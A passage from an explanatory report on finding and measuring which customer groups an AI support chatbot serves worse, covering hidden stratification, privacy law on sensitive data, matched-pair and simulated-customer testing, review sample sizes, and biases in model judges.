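Some groups won't occur to anyone in advance. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes *hidden stratification*, in which a model does badly on a subset of cases that nobody has labelled. One example was an X-ray model for detecting collapsed lungs, which scored 0.87 overall (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork). It scored 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain but only 0.77 for untreated patients, who were in the most danger.

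They tried three ways of finding such subsets. First, an expert can list them in advance. Doing this showed that a model for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, but a list misses any subset the expert doesn't think of. Second, a reviewer can look for patterns in the model's mistakes. A radiologist noticed the missing chest drains this way, though a reviewer may overlook a rare group. Third, software can sort similar cases into clusters and compare their error rates. In the chest X-rays, 84% of a low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% of a high-error cluster, but clustering barely separated the known subsets in a set of bone X-rays.

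Computer scientists call the automated search *slice discovery*. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early tools looked only at recorded attributes, and later ones grouped cases by a model's internal representation of them. *BehaviorBox* looks for cases where two models perform differently, which can help an operator find out which customers a new chatbot serves worse than the old one.

An operator could adapt a method from two studies of conversations between AI agents. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) used a language model to describe what had gone wrong in 700 failed conversations, without giving it a list of failure types. Software then grouped the descriptions into 16 clusters by their wording. Each cluster's name had to refer to observable behaviour, such as failing to confirm a layout. *PARLEY* (2026) covered successful conversations as well as failures, and had the model describe errors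 in general language so that task-specific vocabulary wouldn't determine the clusters.

These clusters are kinds of failure, but an operator needs groups of customers. If 40% of failed conversations are about bills, but so are 40% of all conversations, then conversations about bills fail no more often than average. The operator should cluster failed and successful conversations together, calculate the failure rate in each cluster, and then read samples from the worst ones to see what the customers have in common.

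Clustering by meaning could also hide dialect speakers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that developers train medical-imaging networks to ignore variations that shouldn't matter, so a network's representation may leave out the trait that causes its errors. Software that treats a question in dialect and its standard version as the same would put both in one cluster, even if the chatbot answers them differently, as Amazon's Rufus did. An operator should therefore also cluster on spelling, message length and device.

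A group found in this way needs to be confirmed with fresh data, because the search picks the worst of many results, and that result is partly due to luck. If 50 clusters of 100 conversations all had a true error rate of 10%, the worst cluster would show an error rate of about 17% on average. In the next 100 conversations of the same kind, its expected error rate would be 10%.

*FailureScope* (2026) guards against chance by shuffling each model's failures 1,000 times and checking that the real clusters are more cohesive than the shuffled ones. Passing this check is evidence of a pattern somewhere in the data, but it doesn't confirm that any one cluster is a badly served group. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) treats an underperforming cluster only as a reason to investigate further, and requires each subset to be large enough to test. Barocas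 and colleagues likewise separate exploratory evaluations, which suggest hypotheses, from confirmatory ones, which test them.

The operator should write down a rule for who belongs to the new group, then apply it to later conversations before anyone looks at how they ended. The rule mustn't include signs of failure. For example, a group defined as "customers who had to repeat themselves" will always look badly served, because having to repeat oneself is part of the bad service.

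### Combinations of traits

A chatbot can serve two groups well on average but fail the people who belong to both. In a hypothetical example, a fifth of conversations come from customers aged 65 or over, and a fifth of each age group's conversations are by voice.

| Error rate | Text | Voice | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 5.6% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 65 and over | 2.5% | 15% | 5% |
| All ages | 5% | 5% | 5% |

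Breakdowns by age and by channel would both show an error rate of 5% for every group, even though the rate for older voice callers is 15%. Differences are unlikely to cancel out so exactly. More often, the separate breakdowns would show a small difference. If everyone except older voice callers had an error rate of 5%, the rate would be 7% for older customers and 7% for voice callers, and an operator might dismiss both.

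The best-known real case comes from Gender Shades, a study of software that guesses gender from photographs. As Barocas and colleagues recount, all three commercial products had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or people with darker skin overall. Something similar may happen in customer service. FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances* reports that people with several characteristics of vulnerability were particularly likely to have trouble with financial firms. This could just be separate difficulties adding up, but those customers need monitoring either way.

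No operator can check every combination. The twelve groups in the sample list make 66 pairs and 220 sets of three, and many of these would be tiny. If 5% of conversations have one trait and 4% have another, and the two are unrelated, only 20 conversations in 10,000 have both. It makes sense to choose a few pairs in which both traits could contribute to the same error, such as age and a bad line, or debt and limited English. For pairs that seldom occur in live traffic, the operator can recruit testers. Gender Shades took a comparable step, introducing a more balanced photo collection because women with darker skin made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two existing ones.

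### Sensitive data and privacy law

Firms are often least free to record the traits that matter most for discrimination. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, and the UK has kept similar rules. Age, sex and debt are not special categories, so an operator can monitor several groups in the sample list under the ordinary rules, which still require a lawful reason. An ethnicity guessed from a surname probably counts as special category data too, so using proxy labels doesn't avoid the law.

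The EU has widened the exception that lets firms use special-category data to find bias in AI systems. The original AI Act allowed this only for providers of "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which also covers firms that provide or deploy other AI systems. A telecoms support chatbot would normally come under this wider provision. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

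A firm may use the exception only if it is strictly necessary for detecting or correcting biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The firm limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
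- Only authorised people can use the data, and the firm documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

An operator has a good argument that it meets the first condition for dialect and ethnicity, since simulated customers concealed the dialect gap in the experiment by Seshadri and colleagues. The ban on access by other parties is harder to comply with for a firm whose chatbot or monitoring runs on a supplier's computers. Having to delete the data makes it harder to follow a group for years, though the firm could keep anonymous totals as a baseline. Article 4a does not require operators to look for bias in such systems.

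In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data-protection bodies called for the exception to have a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. Separate proposals to amend the GDPR itself still had to go through the legislative process as of July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Article 4a doesn't apply in the UK, where the Data Protection Act 2018 has its own provision for checking whether groups are treated equally. It covers data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. A firm can't use the provision to make decisions about the individuals concerned, and they can tell the firm in writing to stop using their data. According to Which?, the newer Data (Use and Access) Act is more permissive about automated decisions, but only if they don't involve special-category data. An operator therefore has a legal reason to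 keep the labels it uses for monitoring out of the records its chatbot reads. It also has a practical reason, because irrelevant facts about a user can change a model's answers.

A company can report on groups without showing analysts who belongs to them. One team can store customers' traits under random customer numbers, while software matches the traits to conversation results and releases only totals. The software should withhold totals for very small groups. It should also refuse requests for totals from two groups that differ by one person, because subtracting one total from the other would reveal that person's result.

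Randomised response gives customers more protection. Before a survey answer leaves the customer's phone, software reverses it with a probability of, say, 20%, so nobody at the operator can tell whether a particular "yes" is true. If 10% of customers belong to the group, only 31% of those recorded as "yes" are members, as are 2.7% of those recorded as "no". A hypothetical 8-point gap in error rates would appear as about 2.2 points. Unlike the errors in a proxy label, the reversals happen at a known rate and don't depend on how well the chatbot serves someone, so the operator can correct for them. However, it needs about six times as many answers for the same precision.

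Even with these protections, there are serious reasons not to collect sensitive traits. Barocas and colleagues point out that a dataset of group membership can itself be harmful, that inferring someone's group imposes a label on them, and that people may not want the evaluation at all, whatever its benefits. Thieves and sales teams would also value a list of customers who are ill or in debt. It is reasonable for customers to withhold this information if they fear getting a worse deal.

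Without the data, an operator can't find out whether it is serving these customers badly, and they suffer as a result. That reason for collecting it seems to me to outweigh the objections if the operator runs a voluntary survey of a random sample, with a fixed deletion date and no link to sales or pricing. It is a much weaker reason for guessing the ethnicity of every customer, which exposes far more people and, as the North Carolina figures show, may not measure the gap correctly.

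## Testing for group differences before launch

An operator can test for some group differences before it has any group labels, because it decides who the customer is in each test. The simplest method is matched-pair testing, in which reviewers give the chatbot the same request in two wordings and check whether both lead to the right result.

### Writing the pairs

Testers take a real request from the operator's logs, with personal details removed, and rewrite it as customers from the groups on the monitoring list might have phrased it. The wordings in this table are invented.

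| Customer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standard version | "Why have you charged me a late-payment fee, and can I pay the bill in instalments?" |
| Second-language English | "I have one fee for late pay, why? It is possible I pay in parts?" |
| Low literacy | "why you charge me late can i pay bit at a time" |
| Distress | "Another fee and I haven't got it. I can't cope with this. Can I pay it in bits?" |
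| Carer | "I look after my dad and you've charged him a late fee. Why, and can he pay in instalments?" |
| Dialect | To come from someone who speaks it |

The dialect row is empty because invented dialect is unreliable. Harvey and colleagues warn against having a language model write it, since models exaggerate a dialect's features and reproduce outsiders' imitations of a group. The rule-based software they used to test Amazon's Rufus left many of its Chicano English versions identical to the originals and changed some Appalachian ones so much that the researchers discarded and regenerated them. They accept such software for outside auditors with little money, but say that a company testing a chatbot during development shouldn't use it in place of real speakers.

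The account facts must stay the same across versions, so testers send each version to a test account with the same bill and missed payment, and reset the account after every run. Microsoft's *Taming Complexity* (2025) describes templates that a script fills with business data, along with a list of the tool calls the chatbot should make. Testers can compare that list with the actual calls to find skipped steps.

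The right result can differ between versions with the same facts. The distressed customer should hear about help with debt, and the carer may need the father's permission before the chatbot discusses his account, so reviewers need a written answer key for each version.

Chatbots can also answer the same message differently on different days, so testers should run the standard version several times to see how much results vary by chance. Harvey and colleagues skipped this step only because Rufus kept giving the same answers.

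### A worked example

Suppose an operator tests 200 requests, each in standard English and in the words of a customer from Glasgow.

| Hypothetical result | Glasgow version right | Glasgow version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version right | 160 | 20 |
| Standard version wrong | 8 | 12 |

The chatbot gets 90% of the standard versions right and 84% of the Glasgow ones. Both versions had the same result in 172 pairs, so the evidence of a difference comes from the other 28. The chatbot got only the standard version right in 20 of these and only the Glasgow version right in 8. If wording made no difference, each of the 28 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen 3.6% of the time (the exact McNemar test). An ordinary comparison of 90% with 84% gives about 7%, because it ignores that some requests are hard in any wording. The estimated gap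 is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11.

An operator that tests five rewritten versions this way has up to a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Harvey and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported. The 3.6% result would not pass if it were the smallest of five and the rest were well above 5%. It would then make sense to test more Glasgow requests, since the best estimate is still a 6-point gap.

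Reading the failed pairs can be more useful than the test itself, because it can reveal a fault specific enough for a developer to fix. With Rufus, the researchers noticed that many failures involved a missing "is", as in the question about the washable jacket. On questions about a specific product, Rufus was wrong 6% of the time when the verb was there (6 of 108) and 69% of the time when it wasn't (25 of 36).

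### Testing whole conversations

A single reply can't show what happens when a customer pushes back or leaves. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 132 customer-service cases. Language models played eight kinds of customer, each with one habit, and a neutral customer who went through every case three times. All eight started from the same opening question and first reply as the neutral customer.

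Averaged over 14 chatbot models, the case completion rate was 7.2 percentage points lower for customers who gave up early than for neutral ones. Nearly all of the drop came from the 34 cases in which the policy required a handoff after a refusal, where completion fell from 71.6% to 47.7%. In these cases, the chatbot was supposed to take a callback number and alert a manager, but the customer had already said "never mind".

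Customers who asked for explanations did about as badly (−7.5 points), but for the opposite reason. The chatbot correctly approved their request, but when they then asked why the problem had happened, it often passed them to a manager unnecessarily. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7% of cases with customers who doubted themselves and 72.0% of the same cases with customers who wanted explanations.

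The missed callback is the worse failure because the customer lost a right to have the refusal reviewed, whereas an unnecessary handoff wastes some time. In both cases, the chatbot's decision was right about as often as with neutral customers, so a test that checked only decisions would have missed the problem. The study measures habits, though, and can't show which groups have them. With 132 cases, the estimated effect of a habit on any single model is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

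### Nubank's simulated customers

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank uses simulation to decide which new versions of its card chatbots are worth trying on real customers. A simulator called Snowglobe takes a description of the chatbot and its tools, and optionally past conversations. It infers what customers might want and creates simulated customers, each with a goal, a style and some account data. A language model then plays each customer and replies to the chatbot's messages.

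When the chatbot calls a tool, the simulator intercepts the call and makes up a reply that fits the customer's data and any earlier replies. For example, if the chatbot orders a replacement card, nobody posts one. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes.

To see how closely simulated conversations match real ones, the team compared four versions of the card-delivery chatbot that had already served customers. For each version, a model judge applied five pass-or-fail checks to 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones. Two of the checks assessed conciseness.

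| Version | Average failure rate, simulated | Average failure rate, real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 43.7% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 29.7% |

The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the other two. The correlation was 0.74, but with only four versions, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The simulated changes also matched the real ones poorly in size. Between versions 1 and 2, the failure rate rose by 22.5 points in simulation and by 2.9 in reality. A simpler simulator did worse, ranking the best version last.

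In live use, the card-management chatbot that the team developed with the simulator had a self-service rate 4.9 points higher than the card-delivery chatbot it replaced, and a satisfaction score 36.7 points higher. The new chatbot could also handle more kinds of request, so the gains can't all be attributed to simulation.

A later test is better evidence for the method. The team tried 29 configurations of openly available models in over 16,000 simulated conversations, chose one, and adjusted its instructions to reduce a weakness that the simulation had exposed. In an A/B test, the adjusted configuration raised the self-service rate by 8.8 points, with no clear change in satisfaction (−1.2 points, 95% confidence interval −4.0 to 1.6). Trying all 29 on customers would have been slow and given some customers bad service.

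None of this is evidence about groups. Suppose a group with 5% of Nubank's traffic had failure rates of 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% across the four versions, while everyone else's rates were 40.3%, 43.1%, 35.1% and 27.8%. The real averages would be exactly those in the table, and their correlation with the simulation would be the same, even though the group's service got worse with every release. To trust a simulation for a group, an operator would have to compare simulated members with real ones, version by version. The match may well be poorer for that group than for users overall, as it was for AAVE speakers in the study by Seshadri and colleagues.

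### A bank chatbot for customers in distress

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a NatWest chatbot that questions people reporting fraud, scams or disputed payments and sends each case to the right team. The bank's researchers tested it on about 3,000 "digital twins", language models that each simulated a customer using the transcript of a real past call and the matching transaction details. The best model classified cases 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's own experts played the customers, the improvement was 16.0%. The experts may have tested earlier versions, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about the larger figure.

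A second model is meant to detect customers who want to stop or who show signs of vulnerability, and send them somewhere more suitable, such as a specialist phone line. Its precision (the share of its handoffs that were needed) and recall (the share of needed handoffs that it made) were both above 90%. If 500 of 10,000 customers needed a handoff, 90% recall would leave 50 of them with the chatbot. The test relied on a set of trigger phrases, so it shows little about customers who hint at trouble in words the testers didn't think of.

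One of the chatbot's safeguards could harm a group. It blocks messages that aren't in English, and blocking them counts as a success in the tests. A fraud victim who panics and switches to Polish would get no help from the chatbot. An operator that copies this design should at least make a blocked message trigger a handoff.

Atreya and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade conversations and compared its yes-or-no ratings with people's. The ratings matched 79% to 92% of the time on measures such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. That may be no better than chance. If the model and the people each gave a "yes" to three-quarters of conversations, independently of each other, their ratings would match 62.5% of the time. Operators can use a sample of human ratings to correct for some errors of model judges, but this doesn't work if the model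 does no better than chance. People should grade empathy in conversations with customers in distress.

### Too fluent, too patient, too typical

Simulated customers tend to write more than real ones. Nubank's wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, while real customers wrote 19. Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o playing a customer. Simulated customers also gave their details up front, so the chatbot seldom had to infer what they meant. The chatbot succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

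Simulated users are sometimes made patient on purpose. Microsoft's published instructions for one include "Never correct the assistant or point out mistakes." This is a reasonable way to find the chatbot's errors, because the user never helps it recover, but the test can't show which customers would get a mistake corrected and which would give up.

Better instructions may not make a simulator more realistic overall. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one to act more like the people they had studied, some of its behaviors became more realistic, but its overall human-likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

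Stereotypes can have the opposite effect. A model asked to play a confused pensioner may produce someone far more confused than most pensioners, and the chatbot will then appear to fail older customers more often than it does. Because simulated customers can also hide failures by being too patient, an operator can't know whether a simulated gap is too large or too small until it has tested the chatbot with some real people.

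### When to recruit people, and how many

Recruiting is worth the cost when an error could do serious harm, when the operator can't get reliable wording any other way, or when a launch decision depends on the size of a gap. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest running the broad comparison with simulated customers, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

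The task sheet should state what participants need to achieve but not how they should behave. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) kept the goals and facts of each support task but left out instructions about the customer's manner, so participants acted in their own way. Each chat took about five minutes, and a session took 50 to 60 minutes.

Eight participants from a group are enough for a first look, because there is a 94% chance that at least one of them will encounter a fault that affects 30% of the group. Measuring a gap between groups takes many more. These rough figures assume that the comparison group succeeds 90% of the time, that each person does four tasks, and that the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap. They include 30% extra because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

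| Success rate in the group | Gap | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | about 20 |
| 80% | 10 points | about 65 |
| 85% | 5 points | about 220 |

Testing 65 people from each of a dozen groups, at an hour each, would take 780 hours, so most operators would have to choose two or three groups. Online panels are convenient but bad for finding people who struggle to read or rarely go online. Charities and community organisations can reach these people. For recent bereavement or debt, having specialist advisers act out cases may be kinder than asking people to relive their own.

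### What a pass can establish

A failed test is strong evidence that a chatbot has a problem. If it can explain a late fee in standard English but repeatedly can't when a Glaswegian asks in their own words, it has a fault, however rare such customers are. A pass is weaker evidence, because even if 65 people from a group complete 260 conversations without a critical error, the group's true rate of critical errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. That is above the 0.7% that T-Tech found across all its customers.

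Operators also can't determine from test results how many customers a fault will affect. For a chatbot with 60,000 conversations a week, a 6-point gap would mean about 144 extra failures a week if the group had 4% of the traffic, and about 14 if it had 0.4%. Paid participants don't have a real bill to worry about, so they will probably persist longer than someone who has just lost a job.

Some faults are in the systems that carry out the chatbot's instructions. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that tests with made-up tool replies don't cover these systems. If the real ordering system rejects certain addresses, the chatbot could pass every simulated test and still promise customers at those addresses a card that never arrives. The operator might not find out until those customers ask where the card is.

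## Collecting evidence from live conversations and from what customers do afterwards

Once a chatbot is live, its operator can read a sample of conversations and check what later happened to the customers. Reading is slow, and the usual way of choosing conversations provides little information about small groups.

### How many conversations people have to read

In a simple random sample, each group appears roughly in proportion to its traffic share. T-Tech's reviewers checked 722 segments for critical errors, so a group with 4% of the traffic would have supplied about 29. Suppose none of those 29 contained an error. If the group's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that this result leaves plausible is the one that makes that chance 5%:

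p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a sample of 29 conversations from a group contains no critical errors, the group's true critical error rate could still be 9.8%, which is 14 times the 0.7% that T-Tech found overall.

Comparing two groups takes more reviews. The number needed from each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates the operator wants to tell apart. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 1% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.039 ÷ 0.0004, or about 765.

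| Rates to tell apart | Reviews in each group | Random reviews to find that many from a 4% group | Total if both groups are sampled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 58,000 | 4,600 |
| 1% and 3% | 765 | 19,000 | 1,530 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 | 7,000 | 560 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 17,000 | 1,360 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 5,000 | 400 |

The third column slightly overstates how many reviews random sampling needs. A sample of 19,000 would include over 18,000 other customers, which would give a very precise estimate of their error rate, so about 14,500 reviews would be enough to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 3%.

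After launch, Stoianov and colleagues had results for 13,615 consultations from 19 days of review, or about 720 a day. At that pace, 14,500 reviews would take 20 days and 1,530 would take just over two. But a random sample of 13,615 should already contain about 545 consultations from any group that makes up 4% of consultations, enough to estimate an error rate of around 12% to within 3 percentage points. T-Tech could probably break down ordinary consultation errors by group without more reviews, as long as it could label the customers.

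### Choosing more conversations from small groups

In *stratified sampling*, the operator sorts conversations by group first, then draws a set number at random from each. Suppose reviewers read 765 conversations from a 4% group and 765 from everyone else, and find critical errors in 3% of the first set and 1% of the second. Simply pooling the reviews would give an overall rate of 2%, which is much too high, because the group makes up half of the sample but only 4% of the traffic. Weighting each rate by its traffic share gives the right figure:

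0.04 × 3% + 0.96 × 1% = 1.08%

The overall rate would be less precise, though, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 for 1,530 conversations chosen at random.

Groups overlap, and an 80-year-old whose partner has just died belongs to at least two. The operator can draw a single sample instead of a separate one for each group, giving every conversation a chance of selection and raising that chance for the groups it is monitoring. It records each conversation's chance of selection and weights each reviewed conversation by 1 divided by that chance. With 60,000 conversations a week, a reviewed conversation from the 4% group would stand for about 3 conversations, and one from anybody else for about 75. Every conversation needs some chance of selection, or the overall rate will leave out customers whom nobody thought to monitor.

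Operators will also want to read conversations that led to a complaint. These help operators find faults, but they shouldn't count towards the error rate unless the operator weights them in the same way.

Reviewers can miss errors too. T-Tech's assessors had to pass an exam, yet on about 5% of items, fewer than three of the five agreed. That is seven times the critical error rate, so if the disagreements were concentrated in one customer group, requiring three to agree could remove many of that group's real errors from the count. An operator can check for this by reporting disagreement by group. To assess errors affecting dialect speakers, the operator should also include reviewers who speak the dialect.

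### How a model judge can hide a gap

A model judge can grade every conversation, which may solve the problem of small samples, but it can introduce a new problem if it misses a larger share of errors in one group's conversations than in another's.

| Hypothetical example | Most customers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 15% |
| Share of errors the judge catches | 90% | 60% |
| Share of good conversations it wrongly flags | 5% | 5% |
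| Share of all conversations it flags | 13.5% | 13.25% |

For most customers, the judge flags 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% of conversations. For the group, it flags 0.6 × 15% + 0.05 × 85% = 13.25%. The group therefore appears to get slightly better service, even though it experiences 50% more errors. Grading more conversations would narrow the margin of error without correcting this bias.

Checking the judge against people may not reveal this. Gupta and colleagues sensibly rely on a judge only after it reaches a minimum level of agreement with human raters. But the judge in this example would agree with people on 94.5% of most customers' conversations and 89.8% of the group's. If the group had 4% of the traffic, overall agreement would still be 94.3%. The operator has to measure agreement separately for each group and for good and bad conversations. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical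 Accuracy* (2026) points out, a judge that accepts almost everything can look accurate when most answers are right.

If the operator knows how often the judge is wrong, it can correct the flagged share. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard formula, which comes from medical screening:

true error rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

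For the group, this is (13.25 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5) = 15%. For everyone else, it is (13.5 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 10%.

The correction works only if it uses each group's own catch rate. If the operator used 90% for everybody, the group's corrected error rate would be 9.7%, and the gap would still be hidden. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure when comparing two language models on biology questions. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, and using the same correction for both could give high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. The same arithmetic applies to groups of customers.

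No correction is possible if the automatic check never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), the automatic check passed all 100 test conversations with a food-ordering chatbot, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With no flags, the catch rate and the false-flag rate are both zero, so the correction formula divides zero by zero.

The judge used in that check had often noted the problems, but its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. In a larger set of conversations, it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and basket errors under tone of voice. Those scores also had no effect on whether a conversation passed.

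A telecoms operator could make the same mistake with vulnerable customers. If its form has no category for a missed request for help, the judge may record the problem as a lack of warmth. The judge also tended to miss errors that spanned several messages, as missed vulnerabilities often do. For example, a customer might mention losing their job at the start, and the chatbot might ask for full payment five messages later.

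### How many human labels the correction needs

To estimate the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate for a group, people have to label some of that group's conversations as right or wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how uncertainty in those labels carries through to the corrected figure. In terms of error rates, its variance is

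[f(1 − f)/n + p²c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − p)²w(1 − w)/m₀] ÷ (c − w)²

The judge flags a share f of n conversations, and p is the corrected error rate. The catch rate c comes from m₁ conversations that people labelled as wrong, and the false-flag rate w comes from m₀ that they labelled as right. If the judge grades every conversation, n is so large that the first term almost disappears. The rest depends on the human labels, and it is larger for a weak judge because c − w is small and the formula divides by its square.

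The table applies this to the example above, where the true rates are 10% and 15%. It assumes that people label a random sample from each group and that the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

| Method | Human labels needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Model judge with the correction formula | about 1,000 |
| People alone | about 680 |
| People, with the judge used to improve precision | about 390 |

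For this comparison, using the judge with the correction formula takes more human work than ignoring the judge. The third method, PPI++, is better. It starts with the error rate people found in their sample, then adjusts it according to whether the judge flagged more or fewer conversations in that sample than in the whole group. In Fiedler's simulations, it was also more reliable than the correction formula.

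PPI++ needs a fair sample of the conversations it is estimating. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the mix of right and wrong answers has changed since people labelled the sample. The correction formula still works in that case, as long as the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate haven't changed. An operator that labels a fresh random sample each month can use PPI++. With either method, labels from other customers don't make up for leaving a group out of the sample. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own method of adjusting judges group by group.

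Critical errors are too rare for the correction formula to help much. If 1% of conversations contain one, a judge with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-flag rate would flag 5.85% of conversations, and about 85% of those flags would be false. It makes more sense to use the judge to choose which conversations people read. Reviewers could read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest from each group, weighting the results as before. The random sample is essential because any errors the judge misses in dialect conversations will be among those it didn't flag.

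### Do judges treat dialects and languages differently?

The 60% catch rate in the example is invented. No study here measured how many errors a judge catches in different customer groups' support conversations, but several found that verdicts change with language or style.

In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether short texts favoured one of two people, then added typing errors, informal spelling or words from other varieties of English, such as "lah" from Singapore. With a realistic amount of informal spelling and dialect words, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 2.1% of the texts and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on 12.0%. GPT-5.4's rate was almost the same (1.9%) with "lol" instead of "lah", so the changes had little to do with dialect itself.

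Most of the changed verdicts went from neutral to biased. Changes that mostly go one way shift a group's measured rate more than the same number going both ways, which would partly cancel out. However, the task was to spot social bias, which is quite different from catching a wrong answer about a bill.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, LLM judges graded real customer-service transcripts. Changing the human agent's name to suggest a different ethnicity reversed 6.0% of verdicts on average. Adding language cues, such as a few words of Spanish, raised that to 9.7%. Telling the judges to be fair helped only a little. The researchers varied the agent's identity rather than the customer's, so their results don't show how judges would treat a customer's dialect.

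Differences between languages seem to be larger. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had four judges choose the better of two answers. Presenting the same material in Chinese, or in a mixture of Chinese and English, changed 10.7% to 14.4% of their choices. All four judges were most accurate in English, though they didn't systematically favour English answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. An operator should be especially careful with a judge's scores for conversations in Welsh.

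The language of the grading rules also affects the verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, gave six inexpensive models the same rules for support conversations in Korean and English. Verdicts from different companies' models matched less often when the rules were in Korean. Rewording a rule without changing its meaning also changed a model's verdict in 11% to 15% of cases. In one case, the Korean rule was that a counsellor must not finish without summarising. The model correctly recorded that the counsellor had summarised, but marked this as a violation.

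If an operator grades Welsh conversations under Welsh rules and English ones under English rules, some of the gap it measures may come from the difference in rules. It is safer to use one set of rules for everybody and to phrase each rule positively. Having several judges vote may not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that voting adds less than expected when judges tend to make the same mistakes, as they probably would with an unfamiliar dialect.

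### Following customers after the conversation

Some errors don't appear in the transcript. A chatbot can clearly promise a refund, but only the next bill will show whether the customer got it. The operator can check its own records to find out what happened.

| What happens next | When to look | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer contacts the firm again about the same problem | After five days, and again after the next bill | A fault that no answer could have fixed |
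| The customer complains | Within three months | Some people complain more readily |
| The firm gives a credit or corrects the bill | Within three months | Some people push harder for a credit |
| The customer misses a payment | Over the next two bills | Lack of money |
| The customer leaves the provider | Until shortly after the contract ends | A cheaper offer elsewhere |

Even T-Tech's longest time limit for repeat contact, five days, is too short for many billing questions, because a customer who gets a wrong answer about next month's charges may not find out for four weeks. The operator also has to count returns through every channel. If it counts only returns to the chatbot, a customer who gives up and phones instead will look satisfied. Groups that prefer the phone would then appear to have fewer unsolved problems than they do.

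Records cover everyone, so small groups are less of a problem in records than in reviews. With 60,000 conversations a week, a group that accounts for 4% of them has 2,400, about three times the 765 needed to tell a 1% rate from a 3% rate.

All of these outcomes have other causes, which weakens them as evidence. People in debt, for example, miss more payments whatever a chatbot tells them. One way round this is to compare what the chatbot said with what the firm then did. Software can pick out every conversation in which the chatbot quoted an amount, a date or a refund, and check the quote against the next bill. This finds broken promises whether or not the customer notices or complains.

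### Customers who give up or never start

An operator that starts from its list of chatbot conversations misses anyone who avoided the chatbot. It can instead start from an event that makes people need help, such as a sharp rise in their bill. Suppose it follows 2,000 customers whose bills have just gone up, 1,000 of them aged 75 or over and 1,000 younger.

| Hypothetical result | Aged 75 or over | Under 75 |
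|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 200 | 500 |
| Left without an answer | 80 | 50 |
| Got an answer | 120 | 450 |
| Got an answer but made contact again about it within 40 days | 12 | 45 |
| Missed the next payment (out of all 1,000) | 40 | 20 |

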